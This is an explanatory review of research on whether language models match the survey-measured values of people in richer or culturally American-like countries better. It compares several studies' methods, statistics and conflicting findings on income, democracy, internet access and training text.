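A newer method gives similar results for most countries but not for India. *Machine Learning Culture* trains programs to tell members of one culture from members of another, and treats two cultures as further apart when a program can separate them more accurately. Its distances from the United States correlate at 0.76 with those of Muthukrishna and colleagues. Singapore and Peru are among the closest countries, and Egypt and India are among the furthest. India is fairly close on the older measure, so the choice of measure may change the result of a study that includes it.

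### Why economic distance is almost the same as income

For countries poorer than the United States, ranking by economic distance gives the same order as ranking by income. The exceptions are the countries and territories richer than the United States, which has an income per head of $85,810. The Wikipedia page *List of countries by GDP (PPP) per capita* lists ten of them, using World Bank figures for 2023 or 2024, adjusted for local prices. The last column shows the economic distance calculated from these figures.

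| Country or territory | Income per head | Economic distance from the US |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | $150,772 | 0.56 |
| Singapore | $150,689 | 0.56 |
| Ireland | $131,175 | 0.42 |
| Macau | $128,268 | 0.40 |
| Qatar | $126,110 | 0.39 |
| Bermuda | $119,719 | 0.33 |
| Norway | $101,032 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | $93,819 | 0.09 |
| Brunei | $90,007 | 0.05 |
| Cayman Islands | $86,689 | 0.01 |

The list of countries richer than the United States depends on the source and the definition. The International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026 also put Taiwan and Guyana above the United States. The World Bank's *GDP per capita (current US$)* isn't adjusted for local prices, so countries where things are cheaper look poorer. Part of Ireland's GDP is the profit of foreign companies, so using gross national income instead would bring Ireland closer to the United States.

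Most of these places are small, and several rarely appear in value surveys. Muthukrishna and colleagues' table includes only four of them, Singapore, Qatar, Norway and Switzerland, plus Taiwan, which counts as a fifth exception on the 2026 estimates. Log income and economic distance are nearly interchangeable even in a sample with an unusually large share of exceptions. Across these five, Hong Kong, seven South American countries and nine African ones, for example, their correlation would be −0.96. Exceptions make up a smaller share of a typical survey, so the correlation there would probably be even closer to −1.

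Singapore is the best case for testing whether models match a country better when it is rich or when it is economically similar to the United States. It is 1.76 times as rich as the United States, which puts it at the same economic distance as a country with an income of about $48,900. If wealth itself matters, models should match Singapore very well, but if economic similarity matters, they should match it only about as well as that much poorer country. One country cannot settle this, especially as Singapore is also culturally very close to the United States.

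### Separating two overlapping predictors

Separating income from culture is much harder than separating either from something unrelated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models' closeness to countries correlates at 0.60 with income and 0.70 with cultural similarity to the United States, and that income and cultural similarity also correlate at 0.70.

A partial correlation estimates how strongly closeness goes with one predictor once the other is held constant. It removes from both closeness and income whatever cultural similarity can predict, and then correlates what remains:

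partial correlation for income = (0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

The same calculation for culture holds income constant:

partial correlation for culture = (0.70 − 0.60 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.28 / 0.57 ≈ 0.49

The original correlations were only 0.10 apart, but the partial correlations make culture look more than twice as important as income. Small errors in the original correlations can therefore have a large effect on the comparison. If the correlation with income had been 0.65 instead of 0.60, the partial correlations would have been 0.31 for income and 0.45 for culture. A change of that size could easily happen by chance in a study of 50 countries.

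Income by itself explains 36 percent of the variation in closeness, culture by itself explains 49 percent, and the two together explain 51 percent. About 2 of those 51 points are unique to income and 15 are unique to culture. The other 34 could be due to either, and no calculation on these three correlations can divide them.

The overlap between income and cultural similarity makes the estimate for each less certain, because each estimate relies only on the variation that the two predictors don't share. With a correlation of 0.70, cultural similarity predicts 49 percent of the variation in income, so 51 percent is unshared. The margin of error in a regression is then about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with unrelated predictors that together explained the same amount, so 50 countries give roughly the precision that 25 would give if the predictors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.90,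 the margin would be about 2.3 times as wide.

In a study of 50 countries, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the partial correlations would be about −0.07 to 0.47 for income and 0.24 to 0.68 for culture. The data would be compatible with income having no separate link or mattering as much as culture. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats each country as an independent case, but neighbouring countries often resemble each other.

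The comparison may also unfairly favor cultural distance over income, because cultural distance and models' closeness are usually measured with the same survey, as in Atari and colleagues' study, while income comes from national accounts. If the survey happens to include many questions on which Americans are unusual, closeness will correlate more strongly with cultural distance, but not much more strongly with income.

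### When income shapes values

Holding values constant creates a further problem if Inglehart and Welzel are right that income affects values. Values would in turn affect how closely a model matches a country, so comparing only countries with similar values would remove part of income's effect. A study of whether smoking shortens lives would have the same problem if it compared only people whose lungs were equally damaged.

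In the invented example, a regression splits income's correlation of 0.60 into 0.22 that remains after controlling for culture and 0.38 that doesn't. If income causes the difference in values, its total effect is 0.60, and the 0.22 is only the part that works in some other way, such as through how much people write online. If instead values make countries rich, or an older cause produced both, the 0.38 isn't an effect of income. The correlations are the same in each case, so choosing between these explanations requires historical evidence.

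Which figure to use depends on the question. To find out whether models would match a country better if it became richer, a researcher shouldn't hold values constant, because the country's values might change too. Holding them constant makes sense when the question is whether models treat two countries with the same values differently because one is poorer.

### Countries that could separate wealth from culture

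The most useful countries are those where income and culture predict opposite results. Qatar is probably the clearest rich example, since its income is well above that of the United States and its cultural distance is 0.176. Models should match Qatar well if they follow income and badly if they follow culture. Bahrain (0.167) and Kuwait (0.122) are similar, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates aren't in Muthukrishna and colleagues' table, and Qatar and Kuwait are missing from Tao and colleagues' map. Income per head is also only a rough guide to how Gulf citizens live, because foreign workers make up a large share of the population.

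Rich East Asian countries offer limited help in separating the effects of wealth and values, because their values are also fairly close to those of the United States. Japan is as close as Sweden, and Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan are closer still. Singapore, at a distance of 0.038, is closer than Great Britain, and English is one of its official languages. A model could therefore match Singapore well because of the country's wealth, values or language.

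Parts of Latin America are the best test among poorer countries. Argentina (0.071), Brazil (0.072), Mexico (0.077) and Chile (0.078) are all slightly closer culturally to the United States than France, the Netherlands and Germany. Yet on the 2026 estimates, Chile has about 40 percent of US income per head, Argentina 35 percent and Brazil 26 percent. Models should match these countries about as well as they match Germany if culture is what matters, and clearly worse if income is.

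Having English as an official language doesn't determine how close a country's values are to American ones. The Philippines is a former American colony where English is an official language, but its cultural distance from the United States is 0.144, close to China's. Distances vary widely among Zambia (0.083), Zimbabwe (0.110), Nigeria (0.130) and Ghana (0.153), where English is also an official language. If a model matched Filipinos better than their income and values would suggest, the amount of English text from the Philippines would be a plausible reason.

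Kenya would be another good case because English is an official language there and income per head is only about $8,000. It is missing from Muthukrishna and colleagues' table, but *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* has since recalculated the distances with survey data up to the 2017 wave, keeping the older figures only for countries without newer data. The same approach could add any country that has joined the survey since 2014.

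## Does a country's income predict how closely models match it?

Language models usually match people in richer countries better than people in poorer ones, but researchers disagree about how strong the link is. Two teams used the same survey and versions of the same OpenAI model, but one found that income per head was the best of five predictors and the other found that it was one of the two weakest. Neither team tested income against a numerical measure of cultural distance, so their results can't show whether the match depends on a country's wealth or on its values.

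### Early hints

Atari and colleagues found an early sign of this link in 2023. A country's similarity to the GPT model they tested correlated even more strongly with its income per person than with its cultural distance from the United States.

Messner, Greene and Matalone (2023), in *From Bytes to Biases*, also expected models to resemble economically strong countries, because those countries produce more of the online text that models are trained on. They used a different survey, giving ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard 39 questions from GLOBE, a research project on culture and leadership that covers 62 societies. They ran the questions 25 times, turned the average answers into scores on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and power distance, and measured the straight-line distance between those scores and each society's.

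Across all the countries, Messner and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Bard were both closest to English-speaking countries and to countries with lasting economic competitiveness. ChatGPT was closest to Finland (1.21) and French-speaking Switzerland (1.29). Bard was closest to Australia (0.70) and English-speaking Canada (0.73).

This is only weak evidence about income, because competitiveness isn't the same as income per head and some of the matches don't follow income. China was ChatGPT's fourth-closest match, while Greece, which is much richer per head, was among the five furthest from both systems. The prompts also asked about "the way society is", so the answers describe a typical society rather than a preferred one.

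### Five predictors in one regression

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025). They measured each component of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) separately for 64 countries and territories and put all five measures into one regression.

The study tested GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 questions about social values, attitudes and stereotypes from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. It used this older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 gave extreme probabilities and refused more questions. For each question, the researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities for the answer options and each country's real answers. They did this once for an average person in an unnamed country and once for an average person in each named country, and the regression combines the two sets of answers.

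In the results table, a negative coefficient means that countries with more of a quality were closer to the model, with the other four qualities held constant.

| Predictor | Measure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Gross national income per head, adjusted for local prices | −0.47 | .004 |
| Western | Samuel Huntington's classification, yes or no | −0.32 | .047 |
| Democratic | Freedom House's rating of political rights | −0.13 | .185 |
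| Educated | Average years of schooling | −0.12 | .355 |
| Industrialized | A United Nations index of industrial performance | 0.01 | .908 |

When all five country traits were tested together, only income and Western status were statistically significant predictors of how closely models matched a country. Each trait was associated with a closer match when tested alone, although the link with democracy fell just short of significance when the prompt named the country. Education, industry and democracy therefore seem to predict a closer match mainly because they are correlated with being rich or Western.

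Qi and colleagues conclude that income is the strongest predictor, but the two significant coefficients, for income and Western status, are on different scales. A country one standard deviation richer than another is 0.47 standard deviations closer to the model. They coded Western countries as +1 and the rest as −1, so the gap between the groups is twice the coefficient of 0.32, or 0.64 standard deviations. A country would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations richer (0.64 / 0.47) for income to make the same difference.

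They also didn't test whether the two coefficients differ. The p-values imply that each has a standard error of about 0.16. If the estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(0.16² + 0.16²), or about 0.23. The actual difference is 0.15, which could easily arise by chance. The regression is good evidence that income predicts closeness among countries with the same Western label, but not that income matters more than the label.

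A bigger problem is that a yes-or-no Western label is a very crude measure of culture. Singapore and Egypt both count as non-Western, for example, but Singaporeans' values are far closer to American ones. Suppose the model matches Singapore better than Egypt purely for that reason. The label can't account for this because it is the same for both countries, but their incomes differ, so the regression will attribute an effect of culture to income. Replacing the label with cultural distance would make the comparison much fairer.

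Overlap among the five predictors is less of a concern. The variance inflation factors were all below 3, which indicates that the overlap widened each coefficient's margin of error by a factor of at most 1.7.

The scale used for income may matter too. Qi and colleagues used income in thousands of dollars, while economic distance uses its logarithm. In dollars, the step from $2,000 to $4,000 counts a tenth as much as the step from $20,000 to $40,000. The result therefore depends more on differences among middle-income and rich countries than among poor ones.

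### East Asia, Russia and Latin America

Qi and colleagues also grouped the 64 countries and territories by how well the model matched them on each of the 47 questions when the prompt named the country. The model matched two of the four resulting groups clearly better than the other two.

One of the two well-matched groups includes the United States, other English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America. The other includes the main East Asian countries and Russia. Both are richer and better educated than the two poorly matched groups. The East Asian group is the most industrialized of the four, but significantly less democratic than the group with the United States. Evidently, GPT-3.5 Instruct can imitate a country's people fairly well even if the country isn't Western or democratic.

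Income could explain the East Asian result, but so could culture, because values in the rich East Asian countries are fairly close to American ones. Many researchers use East Asia as their example of a non-WEIRD population, and Qi and colleagues sensibly warn that this leaves out the populations that models match worst.

The Latin American countries in the first group are some evidence that culture matters. Several Latin American countries have values close to American ones despite much lower incomes. If only income mattered, they would be unlikely to fall in the same group as the United States.

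The Philippines was the only country labeled Western to fall outside that group. It is poor and culturally distant from the United States, so income and culture both predict this result.

All four groups come from country-prompted answers, so they concern imitation and not the model's default answers.

### A study in which democracy predicts better than income

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) used the same survey wave and nearly the same five country measures. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages.

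Their prompt gave the question and its options, ended with "my answer would be", and did not assign the model a nationality or any other role. For each country, they sampled as many answers from the model as the survey had respondents, and scored closeness with a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. They ranked the countries by closeness and compared this ranking with a ranking on each of the five WEIRD measures.

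| Predictor | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The figures are Kendall rank correlations. Each is the share of all country pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.17 means that the model was closer to the richer country in about 58 of every 100 pairs, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance. A correlation of 0.42 means that it was closer to the more democratic country in 71 of every 100 pairs.

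Kendall correlations are usually smaller than ordinary ones for the same data. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the Kendall correlation of 0.17 for income would correspond to an ordinary correlation of sin(π × 0.17 / 2), or 0.26, and the ordinary correlation for democracy would be 0.61. Even at 0.26, the link with income is weak.

The table also understates how well Western status predicts the match. Western status is a yes-or-no measure, so all countries with the same label are tied. Because of these ties, this version of the correlation couldn't exceed 0.71 even if a model matched every Western country better than every non-Western one. Western status may therefore be a considerably better predictor than income for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

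It is unclear which measure of income these results use. The methods section defines "Rich" as gross national income per head, adjusted for local prices, but the results section says it is "measured by GDP". If this means GDP per head, it makes little difference, because the two measures are closely correlated. If Zhou and colleagues had used total GDP by mistake, a weak correlation would be unsurprising, since populous countries such as Indonesia have large economies but modest incomes. The methods section is probably right, because it is more specific.

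The choice of questions may help explain why democracy was such a good predictor. Zhou and colleagues asked about government, trust in institutions and public order as well as social values. For example, GPT-3.5's answer on confidence in institutions such as the police was "quite a lot", which 60 percent of Germans and 31 percent of Libyans also chose. Its answer on how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives was "not at all", which 77 percent of Singaporeans and 23 percent of Kenyans also chose. These answers depend on how a country's institutions behave as well as on what its people value, so a model whose answers describe a well-run state will match people who live in one.

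Democratic countries tend to be rich and Western, so democracy's correlation might shrink in a regression that included all five measures. Zhou and colleagues calculated the correlation for each measure separately, so their results can't rule this out.

### Imitating people in 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of imitation. It covers nine open models released in 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and two GLM models developed by the Chinese company Zhipu AI with Tsinghua University.

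They asked the model to answer as a member of a small group of people rather than as an average citizen. One prompt, for example, told the model that it was from Ethiopia, was 18 to 24 years old, and had an income on the eighth of ten steps. Each group combined a country with two of four characteristics: gender, age, education and income. This gave 2,420 groups, 34 to 47 per country.

They then compared the model's probabilities for the answer options with the real answers of people in that group:

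accuracy = 1 − Jensen–Shannon divergence

They averaged this over 160 questions, weighting 11 topics equally, and then over all the groups in a country. A country's score therefore measures how well a model imitates different kinds of people there.

Jian and colleagues calculated rank correlations between accuracy and four types of country measure, correcting for the number of tests. The table gives the direction of the significant correlations.

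| Type | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | GDP per head | Higher accuracy in richer countries, for most models |
| Technological | Internet use; Global Innovation Index | Higher accuracy where these are higher, for most models |
| Political | Six World Bank governance indicators, such as rule of law | Higher accuracy in better-governed countries, for almost all models |
| Cultural | Hofstede's dimensions | Higher accuracy with lower power distance, higher individualism and higher indulgence |

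The link with GDP per head was especially clear for GLM-4-9B, which was also the most accurate model overall. But a statistically significant correlation can still be weak. With 59 countries, a correlation of about 0.26 passes the usual 5 percent threshold, although the correction for multiple tests requires a somewhat stronger one. Some of the significant links could therefore be nearly as weak as the one Zhou and colleagues found.

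Jian and colleagues tested one measure at a time, so their results don't show whether income matters once governance or culture is held constant. Rich countries tend to have better governance, more internet users and more individualistic cultures. Any one of these could explain the higher accuracy, and the others would still correlate with it. The results for governance were slightly more consistent than those for GDP, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding on democracy.

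The differences between countries are also fairly small. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst countries ranged from 0.096 to 0.140, with the largest gap for GLM-4-9B. Accuracy varied more between models, from an average of 0.538 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.739 for GLM-4-9B. A rank correlation shows only how consistently richer countries score higher, so it could be strong even if a country's wealth made little practical difference.

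Larger models' scores weren't more even across countries. Scores varied between countries by 4.5 percent of average accuracy for both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (parameters are the internal numbers a model adjusts during training). The largest Qwen model had the most uneven scores of the nine models, at 5.5 percent.

#### The United States and Iraq

About 60 percent of Americans and over 95 percent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely. GLM-4-9B's figure was around 40 percent for both countries, which is too low for both but much further off for Iraqis.

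When the model answered as an Iraqi, its answers to more than half of the questions were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. Jian and colleagues chose these two countries because they are near opposite ends of the accuracy ranking, so most poor countries probably show the pattern less clearly. Even so, naming a country in the prompt doesn't necessarily remove a model's lean towards richer ones.

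#### Robustness

The ranking of countries doesn't depend much on any one topic. When Jian and colleagues removed one topic at a time, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.94 to 0.98 on average, depending on the model. Most correlations with the country measures kept the same direction. Weighting every question equally, instead of every topic, left all the directions unchanged.

They also repeated the accuracy test on the International Social Survey Programme, which covers topics such as health and the environment. Accuracy again differed between countries. This check included only 20 countries, more than half of them in Europe and none in Latin America, so it is a much weaker test for poorer countries.

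Sample size could account for part of the link with income. Some groups contain only 11 people, and the answers of so few people will differ from a model's prediction even if the prediction is accurate for the wider population. Several rich countries have large samples, including Canada (4,018 people), Great Britain (2,600) and the United States (2,596), while many poorer countries have about 1,200. Random error would therefore tend to lower the poorer countries' scores more. Exceptions include Indonesia, a poorer country with 3,200 people, and New Zealand, a rich one with 1,053. Drawing equally large samples from every country would show how much sample size matters.

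### Total GDP and the American outlier

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very strong correlation between a country's total GDP and how well models imitate it. Total GDP reflects population as well as prosperity, so the result isn't about income per person.

Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, were asked to answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. Their answers were close to the middle of the scale whichever country the prompt named. Countries with middling scores, such as India, therefore looked well matched by accident.

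To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divided the distance between a country's real scores and the 20-country average by the distance between the country's real scores and the model's scores. If a country is 20 points from the average and the model is 10 points from the country, the ratio is 2. A model that always gave the 20-country average would score 1 for every country.

The United States scored 1.99, and Germany was second at 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so the models would generally have done better on those countries by giving the 20-country average.

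The United States strongly affects the correlation because it has the largest economy and by far the highest score. Recalculated with the World Bank's 2023 GDP figures, the correlation is about 0.8 for all 20 countries but only about 0.3 without the United States. China has the second-largest economy but scores 0.87, below Spain and the Philippines.

Some link with economic size remains without the United States. The rank correlation between GDP and score, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about 0.7 with the United States and only slightly lower without it. Models may well imitate people in larger economies better, perhaps because there is more text by and about them. Sukiennik and colleagues also found a very strong correlation between score and the share of web content in a country's main language, but the United States is far ahead of every other country on that measure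 too.

The scores follow income per head only loosely. India and the Philippines score 1.02 and 0.98 despite their low incomes. France (0.96), South Korea (0.79) and Portugal (0.62) are much richer per head but score lower. These figures are weak evidence about income in either direction, because they cover only 20 countries and rely on a survey whose scoring constants researchers can set themselves.

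### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | Type of answer | Questions | Measure of closeness | Predictors | Link with income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Default and country-prompted combined | 47 on social values | Wasserstein distance | Five together | Strongest of five |
| Zhou and colleagues | Default | A wide range of topics | Jensen–Shannon | One at a time | Weak |
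| Jian and colleagues | Country-prompted | 160 on 11 topics | Jensen–Shannon | One at a time | Positive for most models |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | Country-prompted | 24 from Hofstede's survey | Ratio of distances | One at a time | Not tested |

The sharpest disagreement is between Qi and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. Both teams tested a version of GPT-3.5, so the model is unlikely to be the main reason. The country data can't explain it either, unless Zhou and colleagues did use total GDP.

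Testing predictors together rather than separately probably explains why democracy mattered in one study and not in the other, but it doesn't explain the results for income. Holding other measures constant usually weakens a predictor that overlaps with them, so Qi and colleagues' method should have made income look less important than Zhou and colleagues' did. When Qi and colleagues used income as the only country measure, its coefficient was −0.56 for country-prompted answers, compared with an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.26 on Zhou and colleagues' figures.

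The type of prompt doesn't explain the weak result either. Zhou and colleagues didn't name a country in their prompts, but Qi and colleagues found that income mattered even more when prompts didn't name one.

That leaves the questions and the measure of closeness as the most likely causes. People's answers to questions about institutions may depend more on how they are governed than on how rich they are. Qi and colleagues ask about social values, such as attitudes to family and work, which economic security could plausibly influence more.

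The choice of closeness measure matters most on questions with many options. Suppose a model rates something 8 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable it is, while everyone in a middle-income country says 6 and everyone in a poor country says 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives both countries the maximum distance of 1, because neither shares any answers with the model. Wasserstein distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 0.22 (2/9) for the middle-income country and 0.78 (7/9) for the poor one. A link between income and closeness could therefore appear with one measure but not the other.

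This probably affected Zhou and colleagues more than it would have affected Qi and colleagues. By Jian and colleagues' count, the survey's ethics questions have ten options each, while its social values questions average about three. But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Jian and colleagues also used Jensen–Shannon divergence and still found a link with income for most models. Scoring one set of answers with both measures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

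### Economic distance and newer models

These studies use income per head, GDP per head, total GDP or competitiveness as predictors, and none uses economic distance from the United States.

Singapore is the only country in Jian and colleagues' sample that is clearly richer per head than the United States. Ranking the 59 countries by economic distance from the United States instead of GDP per head would lower Singapore's position but keep the others in the same order. Even if Singapore fell 15 places, the two rankings would correlate at 0.99. The correlations with accuracy would therefore hardly change, so they can't show whether accuracy is related to a country's wealth or to its economic similarity to the United States.

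The studies also provide little evidence about current models. Jian and colleagues published their results in 2026, but the newest models they tested, the Qwen2.5 family, came out in 2024. Sukiennik and colleagues' newest models are also from 2024, and the other studies tested nothing newer. The link with income could be stronger, weaker or absent in models released in 2025 or 2026.

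## Do internet access and training text explain the link with income?

Internet access and training text probably explain part of the link with income, but nobody knows how much. People in richer countries are more likely to be online, so more of the text that models learn from could express their views. But no study has measured how much of a model's training text comes from each country, and the indirect measures researchers use instead give conflicting results. Comparisons of models with different training text suggest that the text matters, but the effects are uneven and often small. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2024.

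### From income to a model's answers

The explanation is a chain of four links, and each link makes its own prediction.

| Link | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Higher incomes let more people get online | Richer countries have a larger share of their people online |
| People who are online publish text | Countries with more internet users supply more text |
| Developers keep some of this text and discard the rest | Closeness follows a country's share of the training text better than its share of the web |
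| Models absorb the views that are common in the text | A different mix of text produces different answers |

The link between national income and internet access is well established. More than nine in ten people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with roughly a quarter in low-income countries.

The second step, from internet access to training text, is weaker because the amount of text depends on the number of people online, not the share of the population. A country of 100 million people with 30 percent online has 30 million possible writers, while a country of 5 million with 95 percent online has fewer than 5 million. If the amount of text determined how closely models match a country's values, they should resemble Indians much more than Finns, yet Finland was the closest country to GPT-4o's default answers on the value map.

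English accounts for over 40 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and no other language reaches 10 percent. But people in Nigeria, India and the Philippines write in English too, so a page's language doesn't show which country it came from.

The third link is filtering, in which developers remove duplicates, spam and text that automatic filters rate as poor. A filter designed around English could easily discard more good text in other languages, but outsiders can't check because most companies don't publish their training data. Qi and colleagues point out that even public training sets often lack information about who wrote the text.

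The fourth link works differently for imitation and for default answers. To imitate Jordanians, a model needs text by or about Jordanians, but its default answers depend on whose text dominates overall. GPT-4o's answers were almost as close to Andorra's as to Finland's, yet Andorra has fewer than 100,000 people, who can't have written much of what the model learned from. The model more likely got its leanings from larger populations with similar values, or from post-training, so its match with Andorra probably doesn't depend on Andorrans using the internet.

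A country's own internet access should therefore matter for imitation but hardly at all for default answers. If rich, liberal countries dominate the training text, a poor country with similar values will match the default answers well even if its own people publish very little.

### Testing the chain with internet data

Qi and colleagues tested whether internet use explains the link between income and closeness in GPT-3.5 Instruct. They couldn't see the training data, so they used three indirect measures of each country's presence in it.

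The number of internet users indicates how many people could have contributed text. The share of people online indicates how well those users represent the population, since a small online minority may think differently from everyone else. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates internet freedom based on obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Qi and colleagues included this rating because people who face censorship may not write what they think.

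The number of internet users in a country didn't correlate with how closely models matched it, so the main test didn't include that number. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that models match a country better because more of its people write online.

They then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the link between income and closeness into an indirect part that runs through another measure and a direct part that doesn't. For internet freedom, the indirect part is the product of two numbers: how strongly income is associated with internet freedom, and how strongly internet freedom is associated with closeness among countries with the same income.

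The table gives results for prompts that name a country and prompts that don't. Negative numbers mean that richer countries were closer to the model.

| Path from income to closeness | Coefficients | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the share of people online | −0.02 and −0.08 | No |
| Through internet freedom | −0.15 and −0.20 | Yes |
| Direct | −0.44 and −0.53 | Yes |

The smaller figures add up to −0.61 and the larger ones to −0.81. Internet freedom accounts for a quarter of each total. The two internet measures leave most of the link with income unexplained.

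The result for the share of people online doesn't show that internet access is unimportant. Internet access follows income closely, so few countries with similar incomes have very different shares of people online, which makes any separate effect of access hard to detect. Any effect of internet freedom is easier to detect because freedom varies more among countries with similar incomes. Singapore, for example, restricts online speech more than most other rich countries do.

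Jian and colleagues found a link between the share of people online and accuracy without holding income constant, so Qi and colleagues' result doesn't contradict theirs.

### What internet freedom might really measure

A mediation analysis can't establish that internet freedom causes a closer match, because nobody changed a country's internet freedom and measured the effect on a model. The method also assumes that nothing else affects both internet freedom and the closeness of the match, but liberal politics could easily affect both.

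Countries that let people speak freely online tend to have liberal laws and tolerant populations, and models' default answers lean towards tolerance and self-expression. Internet freedom would therefore correlate with a closer match even if the model had learned from no text written in the country. Freedom House produces both the internet freedom rating and the political rights rating that Qi and colleagues used to measure democracy, so the two probably overlap a lot. Adding political rights to the mediation analysis would be an easy check.

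Internet freedom accounts for about a third of the link between Western status and closeness, compared with a quarter of the link between income and closeness. We would expect this difference if internet freedom partly measured how liberal a country is.

The larger coefficients in the table probably belong to the default answers, given when the prompt named no country, because Qi and colleagues found a stronger link with income for those answers. If internet freedom worked by improving the supply of honest text from a country, it should matter more when the model is imitating that country. But the indirect path through internet freedom seems to be at least as large for the default answers, where the country's own text should have little influence.

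The comparison of country groups favours internet access over internet freedom, the opposite of the mediation result. GPT-3.5 Instruct imitated well both the group that includes the United States and the group made up of the main East Asian countries and Russia. Both had a larger share of people online than the two poorly matched groups, but the group with East Asia and Russia didn't have significantly more internet freedom than those two.

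However, the analysis could greatly understate the role of text, because internet freedom is at best a rough proxy for the amount of text a model learned from each country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that text explains the whole link between income and closeness. If income correlates with the amount of text at 0.80, and the amount of text correlates with closeness at 0.75, then income correlates with closeness at 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

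Researchers can't observe the text, so they use a substitute that correlates with it at 0.70. If the substitute is related to the other two measures only through text, it correlates with income at 0.56 and with closeness at 0.525. The mediation analysis would give:

effect of the substitute with income held constant = (0.525 − 0.60 × 0.56) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.189 / 0.686 ≈ 0.275

indirect path = 0.56 × 0.275 ≈ 0.15

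direct path = 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45

Even if training text explained the whole link, the analysis would attribute only a quarter of it to text. These figures are nearly the same size as the smaller ones that Qi and colleagues found. Their result is therefore compatible with text explaining the whole link, or with text explaining none of it and internet freedom acting as a proxy for liberal values.

Qi and colleagues also suggest that companies may recruit people from countries with more internet freedom to rate models' answers. If so, post-training would account for part of the indirect path.

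### The share of the web in each language

Sukiennik and colleagues found a correlation between how well models imitate a country and the share of websites in that country's main language, a measure closer to the text itself. They suggest that the amount of training data could largely explain why models imitate the United States so much better than other countries.

The United States, an outlier on both measures, has a large influence on the correlation. Each country is assigned its language's entire share of websites, so the US figure includes English-language websites from Britain, Canada, Nigeria and India. This exaggerates the United States' lead over the other 19 countries and increases its influence on the correlation.

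Several other countries are also credited with far too much text. Portugal gets all the websites in Portuguese, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Spain gets Latin America's Spanish-language websites, and Egypt gets the websites of the whole Arab world.

The opposite problem affects countries where people often write in a second language. The study links India to Hindi and the Philippines to Tagalog, which both have few websites for their number of speakers. Yet the models did better on these two countries than on France or Portugal, whose languages are much more common online. One plausible reason is that many Indians and Filipinos publish in English, which the study counts as American. If so, these scores are compatible with training text mattering, but they are evidence against measuring it by matching each country to one language.

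Sukiennik and colleagues also compared the scores with each country's "digital population", but they report very strong correlations only for web content and total GDP. They describe digital population as a number of people, but the data source they cite gives percentages, so it is unclear whether the number or the percentage failed to predict the scores.

Country-specific web addresses, such as those ending in .br for Brazil and .pt for Portugal, would be a better way to divide a language's text by country, but they would still miss everything people write on international sites.

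### Models with different mixes of languages

A more direct approach is to compare models trained on different text. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, with four models and two countries, Egypt and the United States.

The study paired each of 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey with an American of the same sex, age, education, social class and marital status. Each model answered 30 survey questions as each of these people, in both English and Arabic. An answer scored 100 if it matched the real person's. On questions with ordered options, near misses earned partial credit, such as 67 for an answer one step away on a four-option question.

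The table gives the average scores over both languages.

| Model | Training text | Egypt | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 48.6 | 64.9 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | Mostly English | 46.3 | 63.1 | 16.8 |
| mT0-XXL | Many languages | 45.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 |
| AceGPT-Chat | English, then Arabic | 47.8 | 52.8 | 5.0 |

All four models imitated Americans better than Egyptians, but the gap was much smaller for the two trained on more text in languages other than English. This is weaker evidence that training text affects cultural bias than it first appears, because of where the change in the gap comes from.

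AceGPT-Chat is the most informative case because its developers made it by training LLaMA-2 further on Arabic and English text. The extra training narrowed the gap between the United States and Egypt by 11.8 points, mainly by making the model worse at imitating Americans. The score for the United States worsened by 10.3 points, while the score for Egypt improved by only 1.5.

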